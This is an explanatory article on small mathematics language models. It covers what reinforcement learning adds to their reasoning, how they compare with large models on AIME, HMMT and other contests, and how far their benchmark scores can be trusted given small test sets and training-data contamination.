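The published scores allow answers of up to 61,440 tokens until the end of the second run, and up to 126,976 tokens after that. Prignano and colleagues also tested the earlier stages with the longer limit. Scores are in per cent, and the last column gives the average number of tokens per answer with the longer limit:

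| After | AIME 2026, as published | AIME 2026, longer limit | ArXivMath, as published | ArXivMath, longer limit | Tokens per AIME 2026 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 81.67 | 81.77 | 20.08 | 20.47 | 24,219 |
| DPO | 83.54 | 91.25 | 15.39 | 24.69 | 32,800 |
| First reinforcement learning run | 87.50 | 88.54 | 25.08 | 26.09 | 19,502 |
| Second run | 87.40 | 86.98 | 24.14 | 25.86 | 18,376 |
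| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.35 | 91.35 | 23.52 | 23.52 | 21,121 |
| Third run | 94.01 | 94.01 | 25.08 | 25.08 | 29,863 |

Going by the published AIME 2026 scores, the first run appears to have added four points. With the longer limit, the model scored 2.7 points lower after the run than before it. The run's main effect was to shorten the answers by 41%, so more of them finished within 61,440 tokens. This makes the model much cheaper to use, but it doesn't mean the model can solve more problems.

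With the longer limit at every stage, DPO added 9.5 points and supervised fine-tuning added 4.4, while the three runs of reinforcement learning together lowered the score by 1.6. The later gains also depend partly on longer answers. When Prignano and colleagues cut the answers from the supervised fine-tuning stage to the shorter limit, that stage still scored about 90.4%, three points above the second run. They don't give a short-limit score for the third run, in which answers grew by 41%. They credit that run's gain to the value model and the better starting point, but the extra length probably helped too.

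Reinforcement learning helped more on harder contest problems. On the Apex Shortlist, a set of especially difficult problems chosen by the MathArena project, the third run raised the score from 43.4% to 50.8%.

The model's score on ArXivMath, which has research-level questions, rose only five points from distillation to the end of training. Nearly all of that gain was already present after DPO if the model could write long answers. Prignano and colleagues say the model may struggle with questions that require knowledge of the literature, which practice on contest-style problems wouldn't supply.

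### Created or brought out

Prignano and colleagues believe that, in their setting, reinforcement learning tends only to reinforce behaviour the model already shows. The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models, including Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 32B and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions trained by GRPO. Each model had up to hundreds of attempts per problem.

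The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when both had enough attempts. On the university problems that Google had used to test Minerva, the 32B base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A. The base model's chance of solving B at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99%.

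Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. Of six clear cases, five had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that the base models already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Distilled models, by contrast, could solve problems that their base models could not.

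Whether a method that works once in 256 attempts counts as an ability depends partly on how we define ability. Someone who needs one answer can't use the method without a way to recognize the correct attempt. For that person, reinforcement learning adds something, even if the model could already produce every step.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the limit, arguing that a planned sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base. This is plausible because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier problems could help it solve the harder one some of the time.

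Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places where reinforcement learning changes a solution. They trained Qwen3-4B's base model with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised the base model's score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

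The trained model always began with the word "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way alone raised its score to 13.2%. Later token choices mattered more, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect. A single token can also change everything after it. The base model's answers nearly doubled in length when it used tokens borrowed from the trained model.

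If reinforcement learning only made a model's most likely solutions even more likely, the same result should be possible without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method that raises the probability of each whole solution to the fourth power. After rescaling, two solutions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would have probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16. On MATH-500, the method raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, far below the trained model's 84.4%, and on the AIME it brought no consistent gain. The test isn't conclusive, because the method left 22% of long answers unfinished. But it suggests that training changes which solutions are most likely, as well as how likely they are.

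The loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found also seems avoidable. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model.

### Thirteen parameters

Another way to find out how much a model learns is to restrict how much of it can change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, but let training adjust only 13 numbers. They changed each weight matrix W, one of the large tables of parameters that make up the network, as follows:

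W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v₁₃P₁₃)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns already in W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the thirteen v values. All the weight matrices share these values, so changing one slightly shifts the whole network.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91% when it trained only 13 parameters, and to 95% when it trained 120. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a written solution contains many details that don't matter, and in supervised fine-tuning the model has to learn them all. A reward carries at most one bit of information, but that information is about whether the answer is correct.

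Thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes, too few to hold methods for solving word problems, so those methods must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changes the model's style, for example by making it write longer answers.

The 15-point gain probably overstates even that change. In another test set-up, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and 91.8% after training just 13 parameters. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from answering in the expected format.

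Harder problems required training more parameters. Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 13.3% on AIME 2024 before training, 26.7% after training 392 parameters, 30.0% after training about 100,000, and 40.0% after training all of them. The intermediate scores are rough because the test is so short, but the small updates achieved only about half of the gain from full training. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

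*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that models' parameters moved in nearly a straight line during reinforcement learning. Extending that line after as little as 15% of the training produced models that matched or beat the fully trained ones on MATH. This is weaker evidence that the models had the ability before reinforcement learning, because a straight path through billions of parameters can still carry a lot of information.

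### Random rewards

A model can improve even when its rewards are unrelated to its answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

With random rewards, right and wrong attempts both have an average advantage of zero, so the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. The review lists three competing explanations.

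Clipping limits how much an update can raise a token's probability, and the limit is tighter for unlikely tokens. If the ratio of new to old probability must stay between 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12 before clipping stops it. The limit for a token at 0.9 would be 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random updates may therefore strengthen habits that the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often reasons in the style of computer code, which works well on these problems.

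Contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data, may explain why random rewards can improve scores. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly completed the text of 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only true rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation and proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

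The strength of the model may explain the gains, because a model that is usually right has fewer wrong attempts for chance to reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports this explanation. It rejects contamination as the cause of its own results because its training problems don't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and it calculates that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains.

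Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem of memorized tests by generating new school-level arithmetic problems. They applied reinforcement learning to copies of OLMo-2 7B that its developers had saved during training:

- **After 34 billion tokens**, neither true nor random rewards helped. The average gain was about half a point for both.
- **After 3.9 trillion tokens**, at the end of pre-training, true rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average, from 2.5%. Random rewards added 4.3 points.
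- **After another 5 billion tokens** of higher-quality and more task-focused text, random rewards raised the score by 26.8 points on average, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 78%.

Memorized answers can't fully explain gains on new problems. But random rewards had an erratic effect. Across 12 copies from this last period of training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

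The results for true rewards matter more to a developer. The model's score before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to the score it could reach afterwards. Two copies of the model started at 3.5%, but in their best runs with the same true rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%. Earlier training had evidently given one of them something that ordinary testing didn't detect.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

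If the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on what a model has already learned, a model that responds badly to it should respond well after more mathematical training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OctoThinker*. They first trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B with the same reinforcement learning on about 8,000 contest problems. Qwen improved substantially, and its answers grew steadily longer. Llama improved only slightly, and it got worse on GSM8K. It typically gave a final answer at once and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit.

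Wang and colleagues then continued Llama's pre-training on 200 billion tokens, most of them from mathematical web pages, followed by 20 billion that included worked solutions. This raised its MATH-500 score from 7.4% to between 26% and 31%, depending on the type of solution. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the version trained on long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5 3B.

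The choice of text mattered, as it had for continued pre-training alone. In shorter trials of 20 billion tokens, a collection that a language model had cleaned up led to large gains from reinforcement learning, while FineMath-4plus led to small gains and the same endless repetition. The amount of text also mattered, in a way that fits Mao and colleagues' results. Copies of Llama with 70 and 100 billion tokens of extra training scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one with 100 billion did better afterwards.

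Long worked solutions helped most, but they could also make reinforcement learning unstable, with sudden drops in performance. Wang and colleagues stabilized training by changing the instructions in the prompt and gradually raising the length limit. The same extra pre-training raised Llama 3.1 8B's MATH-500 score from 20.8% to as much as 42.6%. However, they applied reinforcement learning only to the 1B and 3B models.

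## How do small and large models compare on competition problems today?

By late 2026, the best small mathematics models solve more than nine in ten AIME problems on the first attempt, matching some general models hundreds of times their size. Prignano and colleagues published the most useful comparison alongside Limite 1B in October 2026. They ran most of the small models themselves, with 32 attempts at each problem and the same grading program for each contest, so differences in settings distort the results less than usual.

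The scores below are pass@1 percentages. An asterisk marks a model whose scores come from MathArena's leaderboard or the developer's own documentation.

| Model | Released | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | Apex Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | Sept. 2026 | 1B | 94.01 | 83.62 | 50.80 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Sept. 2026 | 2B | 90.21 | 67.80 | 26.86 |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 3B | 93.85 | 78.98 | 46.41 |
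| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Nov. 2025 | 7B | 69.38 | 41.95 | 13.16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Feb. 2026 | 9B | 90.42 | 70.36 | 30.72 |
| Qwen3.5-27B* | Feb. 2026 | 27B | 91.67 | 81.06 | 52.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 31B | 89.17 | 77.08 | 40.16 |
| GLM 5.2* | June 2026 | 753B | 99.20 | 92.50 | 68.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | Nov. 2025 | undisclosed | 91.67 | 86.36 | 66.49 |

Prignano and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, Limite's closest rival, and got scores within 1.1 percentage points of those reported by its developers, Xu and colleagues. They measured 93.9% on AIME 2026, 92.2% on AIME 2025 and 88.2% on the February 2025 round of HMMT, compared with the developers' 94.3%, 91.4% and 89.3%. Prignano and colleagues took the scores for the two largest models from other sources, so they provide no similar check on those.

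### Level on the AIME, behind on harder problems

Limite beats Gemini 3 Pro on only one of five tests, AIME 2026, where it scored 94.01% to Gemini's 91.67%, a difference of 0.7 of a problem out of 30. With so few problems, the choice of problems alone can give a score near 94% a standard error of up to √(0.94 × 0.06 / 30) ≈ 4.3 points, so another year's problems could easily reverse the order. Gemini 3 Pro leads by 4.8 points on AIME 2025, about 6 on the February 2025 HMMT round, 2.7 on the 2026 round and 15.7 on Apex Shortlist.

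GLM 5.2 beats every small model in the table on all three tests. On the 30 AIME problems, Limite misses an average of 1.8 per run and GLM 5.2 misses about 0.25. GLM 5.2's lead over Limite widens as the problems get harder, from 5.2 points on the AIME to 8.9 on HMMT and 17.3 on Apex Shortlist.

The AIME has become too easy to separate many of these models. Alibaba's general Qwen3.5 family ranges from 4 to 397 billion parameters. On AIME 2026, the 4B model scores 89.7% (a statistical estimate), the 9B 90.4%, the 27B 91.7% and the 397B 91.3% (from Xu and colleagues' collection of published results). A hundredfold increase in size adds less than two points. Size still matters a great deal within one family when the problems are hard enough. On the February 2025 HMMT round, the 4B model scores 74.6%, the 9B 83.0% and the 397B 94.8%. On Apex Shortlist, the 27B model leads the 9B by 21 points.

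Limite does better against mid-sized general models. It outscores Gemma-4-31B on all three tests and Qwen3.5-27B on the AIME and HMMT, while Qwen3.5-27B leads by only 1.3 points on Apex Shortlist. MUSE-Glimmer-30B is also very close to Limite, with scores of 93.4%, 80.9% and 51.7%. On contest problems with a final answer, a 1B specialist can now perform about as well as a general model of about 30B from earlier in the same year.

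Limite also outscored its teacher, VibeThinker-3B, unlike the students in most of the earlier distillation experiments. The finished model is 4.6 points ahead on the 2026 HMMT round and 4.4 ahead on Apex Shortlist, and the two tie on AIME 2026. Immediately after learning from VibeThinker-3B, Limite scored only 66.5% on HMMT and 25.3% on Apex Shortlist, even with the longer answer limit. Later training, which also drew on newer and larger Qwen models, raised it above its teacher.

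Among small models, parameter count predicts scores poorly. VibeThinker-1.5B scored 70.9% on AIME 2026, while Olmo-3-7B-Think, released the same month, scored 69.4%. Xu and colleagues compared VibeThinker-3B with ten other models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The best of the ten, a 14B version of Mistral's Ministral 3, scored 85.0% on AIME 2026, more than nine points below VibeThinker-3B.

### Specialists and general models of similar size

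Some of a specialist's lead may come from learning to write long reasoning traces, which by itself also raises a general model's contest scores a lot. Olmo-3-7B-Think and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct are general models with the same base model, but only Think works through problems at length before answering. Think scores 69.4% on AIME 2026 and 13.2% on Apex Shortlist, while Instruct scores 44.3% and 6.2%. A specialist that beats an ordinary chat model by 25 points on the AIME may therefore owe its whole lead to reasoning training.

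A fairer opponent is a general reasoning model of similar size and age. MiniCPM5-2B came out in the same month as Limite and has twice as many parameters. Qwen3.5-9B is seven months older and nine times as large. Limite's lead over each, in points, is:

| General model | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | Apex Shortlist | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-2B | 3.8 | 15.8 | 23.9 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.6 | 13.3 | 20.1 | 8.7 |

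On competition problems harder than the AIME, such as ByteDance's BeyondAIME set, Limite leads by far more than the standard errors of about one point that Prignano and colleagues report for repeated attempts. But its leads also reflect differences in teachers, training material and methods, so they don't measure the effect of specialisation alone. On ArXivMath's research-level questions, Qwen3.5-9B is ahead of Limite.

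VibeThinker-3B had broader training than Limite, covering programming, science and following instructions as well as mathematics. It still beats Qwen3.5-9B by 8.6 points on the 2026 HMMT round and 15.7 on Apex Shortlist, so a 3B model can evidently learn other subjects and remain excellent at contest mathematics. Both VibeThinker-3B and Limite were trained extensively on hard problems with checked answers.

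Specializing in mathematics is not enough either. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B model only on mathematics, and it averaged 45.9% over four contests from 2024 and 2025. VibeThinker-3B, which started from the programming version of the same Qwen2.5 model, scored about 90% on the 2025 contests. The gap of more than 40 points must come mostly from differences in training methods and data.

TwIL-8B, the newest specialist near 8B, supports the same conclusion. The American company webAI released the 8.8-billion-parameter model on 4 November 2026, having trained it for mathematics, programming and following instructions. It started from IBM's Granite 4.2 8B, a general reasoning model that came out on 25 August according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Le Fil IA's *webAI lance TwIL-8B, un modèle de raisonnement de 8,8 milliards de paramètres* (2026) describes three stages of training: supervised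 fine-tuning on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning for correct answers, and more reinforcement learning to reward shorter ones.

By webAI's own figures, TwIL-8B scores 98.2% on MATH-500, against 96.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 88.3% on AIME 2025. Prignano and colleagues measured 88.8% for Qwen3.5-9B on AIME 2025, so the specialist and the general model are nearly level on that test. On AIME 2026, TwIL-8B scores 4.2 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B but uses 38% fewer tokens per problem, about 19,500 against 31,200. webAI also offers a version that reasons for longer. Le Fil IA gives no scores for Granite 4.2 8B, so its figures don't show how much the extra training added.

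Limite's answers to AIME 2026 problems average about 29,900 tokens, nearly the same as webAI's count for Qwen3.5-9B, so longer reasoning doesn't explain Limite's lead over that model. The comparison is approximate because the two models split text into tokens differently.

Another recent 8B model, ZAYA1-8B, scores 71.6% on the 2026 HMMT round, according to Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT '26 Feb*, a page that collects published results. It is a mixture-of-experts model with only 0.7 billion active parameters, but it roughly matches Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters and scores 70.6%. It also roughly matches Qwen3.5-9B, but scores well below VibeThinker-3B and Limite.

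Among models with 9B parameters or fewer, the best contest scores belong to two models with 1B and 3B. The larger size of 8B models is unlikely to be why they score lower. Probably nobody has yet trained an 8B model as well as those two, in which case current 8B scores understate what a model of that size can do.

### Which large models they matched

Claims that a small model has caught up usually name particular large models, and these are often not the leaders of the day. Xu and colleagues wrote on 15 June 2026 that VibeThinker-3B matched or exceeded DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* repeated the comparison, noting that some of the models it matched were 200 to 333 times larger. The scores behind the claim, in per cent, include IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems with final answers:

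| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B, one attempt | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B, 32 attempts combined | 97.1 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8 | 97.9 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 97.5 | 83.1 |

With one attempt, VibeThinker-3B wins only two of the nine comparisons, both on AIME 2026 and one by just a tenth of a point. Combining 32 attempts raises its wins to five, but that is no longer an equal comparison. Overall, VibeThinker-3B comes close to DeepSeek V3.2 on all three tests and clearly trails the other two models on the harder ones. IMO-AnswerBench deserves the most weight because it has more than ten times as many problems as the AIME.

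All three large models had also lost the lead by then. Two days after the VibeThinker report, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded the standings on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 60 points, and GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5, had 51. Gemini 3 Pro was seven months old, and Google had already replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xu and colleagues included Gemini 3.1 Pro in their programming tests but not in their mathematics table.

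Prignano and colleagues made a more modest claim for Limite in October 2026, calling it competitive with models of up to tens of billions of parameters, and their table supports this. But the newest very large model in the table, GLM 5.2, dates from June. Alibaba released its Qwen3.8 models in August, and the Limite team used two of them to write training solutions but left both out of the table. By 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* was presenting tests of two even newer large models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

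The main models compared with TwIL-8B in November, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B, were eight or nine months old. TwIL-8B beat Qwen3.5-9B on 7 of 13 tests across several subjects and Gemma 4 31B on only 3 of 14.

### The delay behind large models

If small models match older leaders, the gap can be measured in months. The cases below take single-attempt scores from the collections of Xu and colleagues and Prignano and colleagues, and look for the first model of 9B or less in either to reach a large model's score:

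| Test | Large model | First small model to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT Feb. 2025 | o3, April 2025: 77.5% | Qwen3.5-9B, Feb. 2026: 83.0% | 10 months |
| HMMT Feb. 2025 | GPT-5, Aug. 2025: 88.3% | VibeThinker-3B, June 2026: 89.3% | 10 months |
| HMMT Feb. 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025: 90.0% | Limite 1B, Sept. 2026: 91.4% | 14 months |
| IMO-AnswerBench | GPT-5, Aug. 2025: 76.0% | VibeThinker-3B, June 2026: 76.4% | 10 months |
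| AIME 2025 | GPT-5, Aug. 2025: 94.6% | none by Sept. 2026 (best 92.2%) | over 13 months |
| Apex Shortlist | Gemini 3 Pro, Nov. 2025: 66.5% | none by Sept. 2026 (best 50.8%) | over 10 months |

A delay of 10 to 14 months is typical, but the delay in any single case is uncertain. Prignano and colleagues themselves measured VibeThinker-3B at 88.2% on HMMT, which is slightly below GPT-5 rather than a point above it. Small models that neither group tested could also have matched the larger models sooner. The Apex Shortlist result is more informative, because the best small model was still almost 16 points behind Gemini 3 Pro ten months after that model came out. The delay on the hardest contest problems is therefore longer, and its length isn't yet known.

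Small models used to take longer to catch up: Minerva 540B was almost two years old when DeepSeekMath 7B passed it on MATH.

The research institute Epoch AI found a similar delay on general tests in 2025. It compared the best models with those that run on a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Many had far more than 8 billion parameters, up to 33 billion, but smaller ones can also fit this pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's o1-mini reached 62.0% in September 2024, and LG's EXAONE-Deep-7.8B reached 62.6% six months later. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

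Part of the delay is unrelated to size, because almost all the small models here are open-weight, and the best open-weight models of any size also trail the closed ones. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) use Epoch AI's combined index of ability to estimate that this gap has averaged four months since January 2026. If the figure holds for mathematics, a small model that is ten months behind the best closed models is about six months behind the best large open model.

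*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on tests that include mathematics has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes the fall to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. A small model that catches up after a year therefore competes with large models that have also become cheaper.

### How quickly size can be traded for time

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a general rule for how fast small models catch up. It defines a model's capability density as

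density = effective parameters / actual parameters

The effective parameters are the number that a model from a fixed reference series would need to perform as well. An 8B model that performs like a 16B reference model has a density of 2. The paper found that the highest density available grows exponentially, and later estimates put the doubling time on reasoning tests at about 3.5 months. A model with one R-th of the parameters should then catch up after

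delay = 3.5 months × log₂ R

DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in May 2025, is a good test case because its size is public, at 671 billion parameters. About nine months later, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher on both AIME 2025 (88.8% to 87.5%) and the February 2025 HMMT round (83.0% to 79.4%). R1 has 671 / 9 ≈ 75 times as many total parameters, so the formula predicts a delay of 3.5 × log₂ 75 ≈ 22 months. If we count only the 37 billion parameters that R1 uses for each token, the ratio is about 4 and the predicted delay is 7 months. The small model therefore caught up on contest mathematics much sooner than the formula predicts from total size, and roughly when it predicts from active size.

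One pair of models isn't enough to show which count is right, and density is harder to measure than the formula suggests. The 2024 paper acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a language model's absolute ability, so it compares models with a reference series on common benchmarks. If those benchmarks overstate small models' ability, the density estimates for those models will be too high as well.

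The rule also fails for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how well 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, recalled facts. It fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months

with β₁ = 0.149, so doubling a model's size is worth 0.149 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 4.5 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, models of constant size would gain those 4.5 points every 3.5 months, or about 15 points a year. The actual gain was 0.13 points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Newer small models reason much better than old ones of the same size but don't recall more facts.

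Xu and colleagues had proposed the same division to explain VibeThinker-3B's results. In their view, solving a contest problem depends on a compact set of skills, such as searching for an approach, checking conditions and correcting errors, which a few billion parameters can hold. Facts share no such core, so storing more of them takes more parameters. Contest problems suit small models because they draw on a limited body of standard results. Problems that require an obscure theorem should favour large models for much longer.

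## Can the competition scores be trusted?

Most contest scores for small models come from exams with about 30 problems. The problems and their answers are online, and developers often test their own models. Any of this could make a small model look better than it is.

### Thirty problems

Testing a model repeatedly on the same 30 AIME problems shows how well it does on those problems, but not how typical they are. Suppose a model always solves 28 of them and never solves the other two. It will score 93.3% every time. But another year's exam might contain no problems the model can't solve, or four, and its score would then be 100% or 87%.

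For n problems with k attempts at each, the standard error (SE) of a score is given by

SE² = V / n + W / (n × k)

Here p is the model's chance of solving a particular problem, V is the variance of p across problems, and W is the average of p × (1 − p), which measures luck within each problem. V and W always add up to s × (1 − s), where s is the model's average score. So with one attempt per problem, the formula reduces to the one in the previous section, which gives 4.3 points for a score of 94%.

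More attempts reduce only the second term, the variation between runs. For Limite 1B on AIME 2026, Prignano and colleagues report a standard error of 0.54 points over 32 runs, counting only this variation. The standard deviation for a single run is therefore about 0.54 × √32 ≈ 3.1 points. Removing this from the total of 4.3 points leaves √(4.3² − 3.1²) ≈ 3 points for the choice of problems. As an estimate of how Limite would do on AIME exams in general, its 94.0% score therefore has a standard error of about 3 points, several times the published figure.

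The choice of problems matters less when two models take the same exam, because a hard set tends to lower both scores. Larger tests also reduce the uncertainty in each score. On the 400 problems of IMO-AnswerBench, VibeThinker-3B's 76.4% has a standard error of at most √(0.764 × 0.236 / 400) ≈ 2.1 points.

Luck also affects a model's score more when researchers test it only once or twice. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that published tests of small reasoning models used anywhere from 1 to 64 attempts per problem. They ran DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on AIME 2024 ten times. It averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, so roughly one run in three would miss the average by more than six points. They recommend at least ten runs for a test as small as AIME.

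Some published improvements disappeared when the models were retested under equal conditions. The three Open-RS models were made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, with reported gains of 10 to 15%. In the new tests, they scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, kept its lead, with 37.0%.

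Errors of a few points could reverse a narrow lead such as Limite's over Gemini 3 Pro, but they are too small to account for VibeThinker-3B's 24-point lead over Olmo-3-7B-Think on AIME 2026.

### Test problems in the training data

A model trained on a problem and its answer may recall the answer instead of working it out. The completion test described in the section on reinforcement learning can detect this. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 8B completed fewer than 4%. Qwen could not have guessed the exact wording of so many problems, so its training text almost certainly contained them. This makes MATH-500 scores weak evidence of ability for this model and others built on it. Scores on newer contests are safer evidence, because the Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and their original training can't have included AIME 2025 or AIME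 2026.

Developers try to remove test problems from their training data. The simplest filters look for runs of words that also occur in a test, and Xu and colleagues used one on VibeThinker-3B's fine-tuning data. A reworded problem can get past such a filter. "Find the last digit of 7⁵⁰" and "What is the units digit of 7 to the power of 50?" are the same problem, but the longest run of words they share is "digit of". A second kind of filter compares meaning instead of wording.

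In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) describe how they built OpenMathReasoning, the collection that Hassid and colleagues later used. They extracted about 550,000 usable problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, used a language model to compare them with problems in well-known tests, and removed roughly 10,000 that were closely similar. Anyone who gathers contest problems from the web without a good filter will probably gather test problems too.

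Limite's training data is recent enough that it could include problems from AIME 2026. Most of the pre-training text ends in late 2025, but a small part of the web text runs into early 2026, about when the exam took place. Prignano and colleagues filtered the pre-training text against every test they report, first by wording and then, less strictly, by meaning. They did the same with the data for the later training stages, which used solutions from models released months after the exam.

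The scores of Limite's base model are another check for leaked exam problems. When prompted to reason before answering, it scored 15.5% on AIME 2024, 23.9% on AIME 2025 and 16.9% on AIME 2026. If the newest exam had leaked into pre-training, we would expect the 2026 score to be unusually high, and it isn't. The higher 2025 score might come from memorized problems, but with only 30 problems per exam, it could easily be chance. Prignano and colleagues also trained three copies of the base model on about 6 billion more tokens of high-quality text and averaged the copies' parameters. The resulting model scored between 32.9% and 34.1% on each exam.

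A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it, by saving many copies during training and keeping the one that scores best. Prignano and colleagues say they kept the copy from update 213 of their first reinforcement learning run partly because of results on the tests they report. This probably raised their scores only slightly. If they had picked the highest scorer among ten equally good copies, each measured with an error of 0.54 points, luck would have added about 0.8 points to its score.

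### New problems for old

Another way to detect memorization is to write new problems that resemble the old ones. If we change 48 to 56 in the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips, the method stays the same but the answer goes from 72 to 84, so a model that has only memorized the original will fail.

Researchers tried both approaches on GSM8K in 2024. The company Scale AI commissioned more than 1,000 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on these than on the originals, while the leading large models lost very little. Researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning existing problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant detail. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite work of this kind as evidence that small changes to a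 question can cause even leading models to make mistakes.

The GSM1k result suggests that the best large models relied less on memory, but not necessarily because of their size. In several families, models of almost every size did worse on the new problems, which points to the family's training data as the cause. Both studies also used school problems and came before today's small reasoning models.

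For contest mathematics, each new AIME does the same job. DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled students came out shortly before AIME 2025, so none of them could have trained on it. Moshkov and colleagues tested them all on two years' exams, with 64 attempts at each problem. The scores are in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26.8 | 21.4 | −5.4 |
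| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 38.6 | −15.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.8 | 48.4 | −17.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 66.9 | 51.8 | −15.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 79.1 | 64.3 | −14.8 |

The 7B student lost one point more than its teacher, which is almost 100 times as large. The student lost 29% of its original score, and the teacher lost 19%. The scores could have dropped because the models had memorized 2024 problems, because the 2025 exam was harder, or both.

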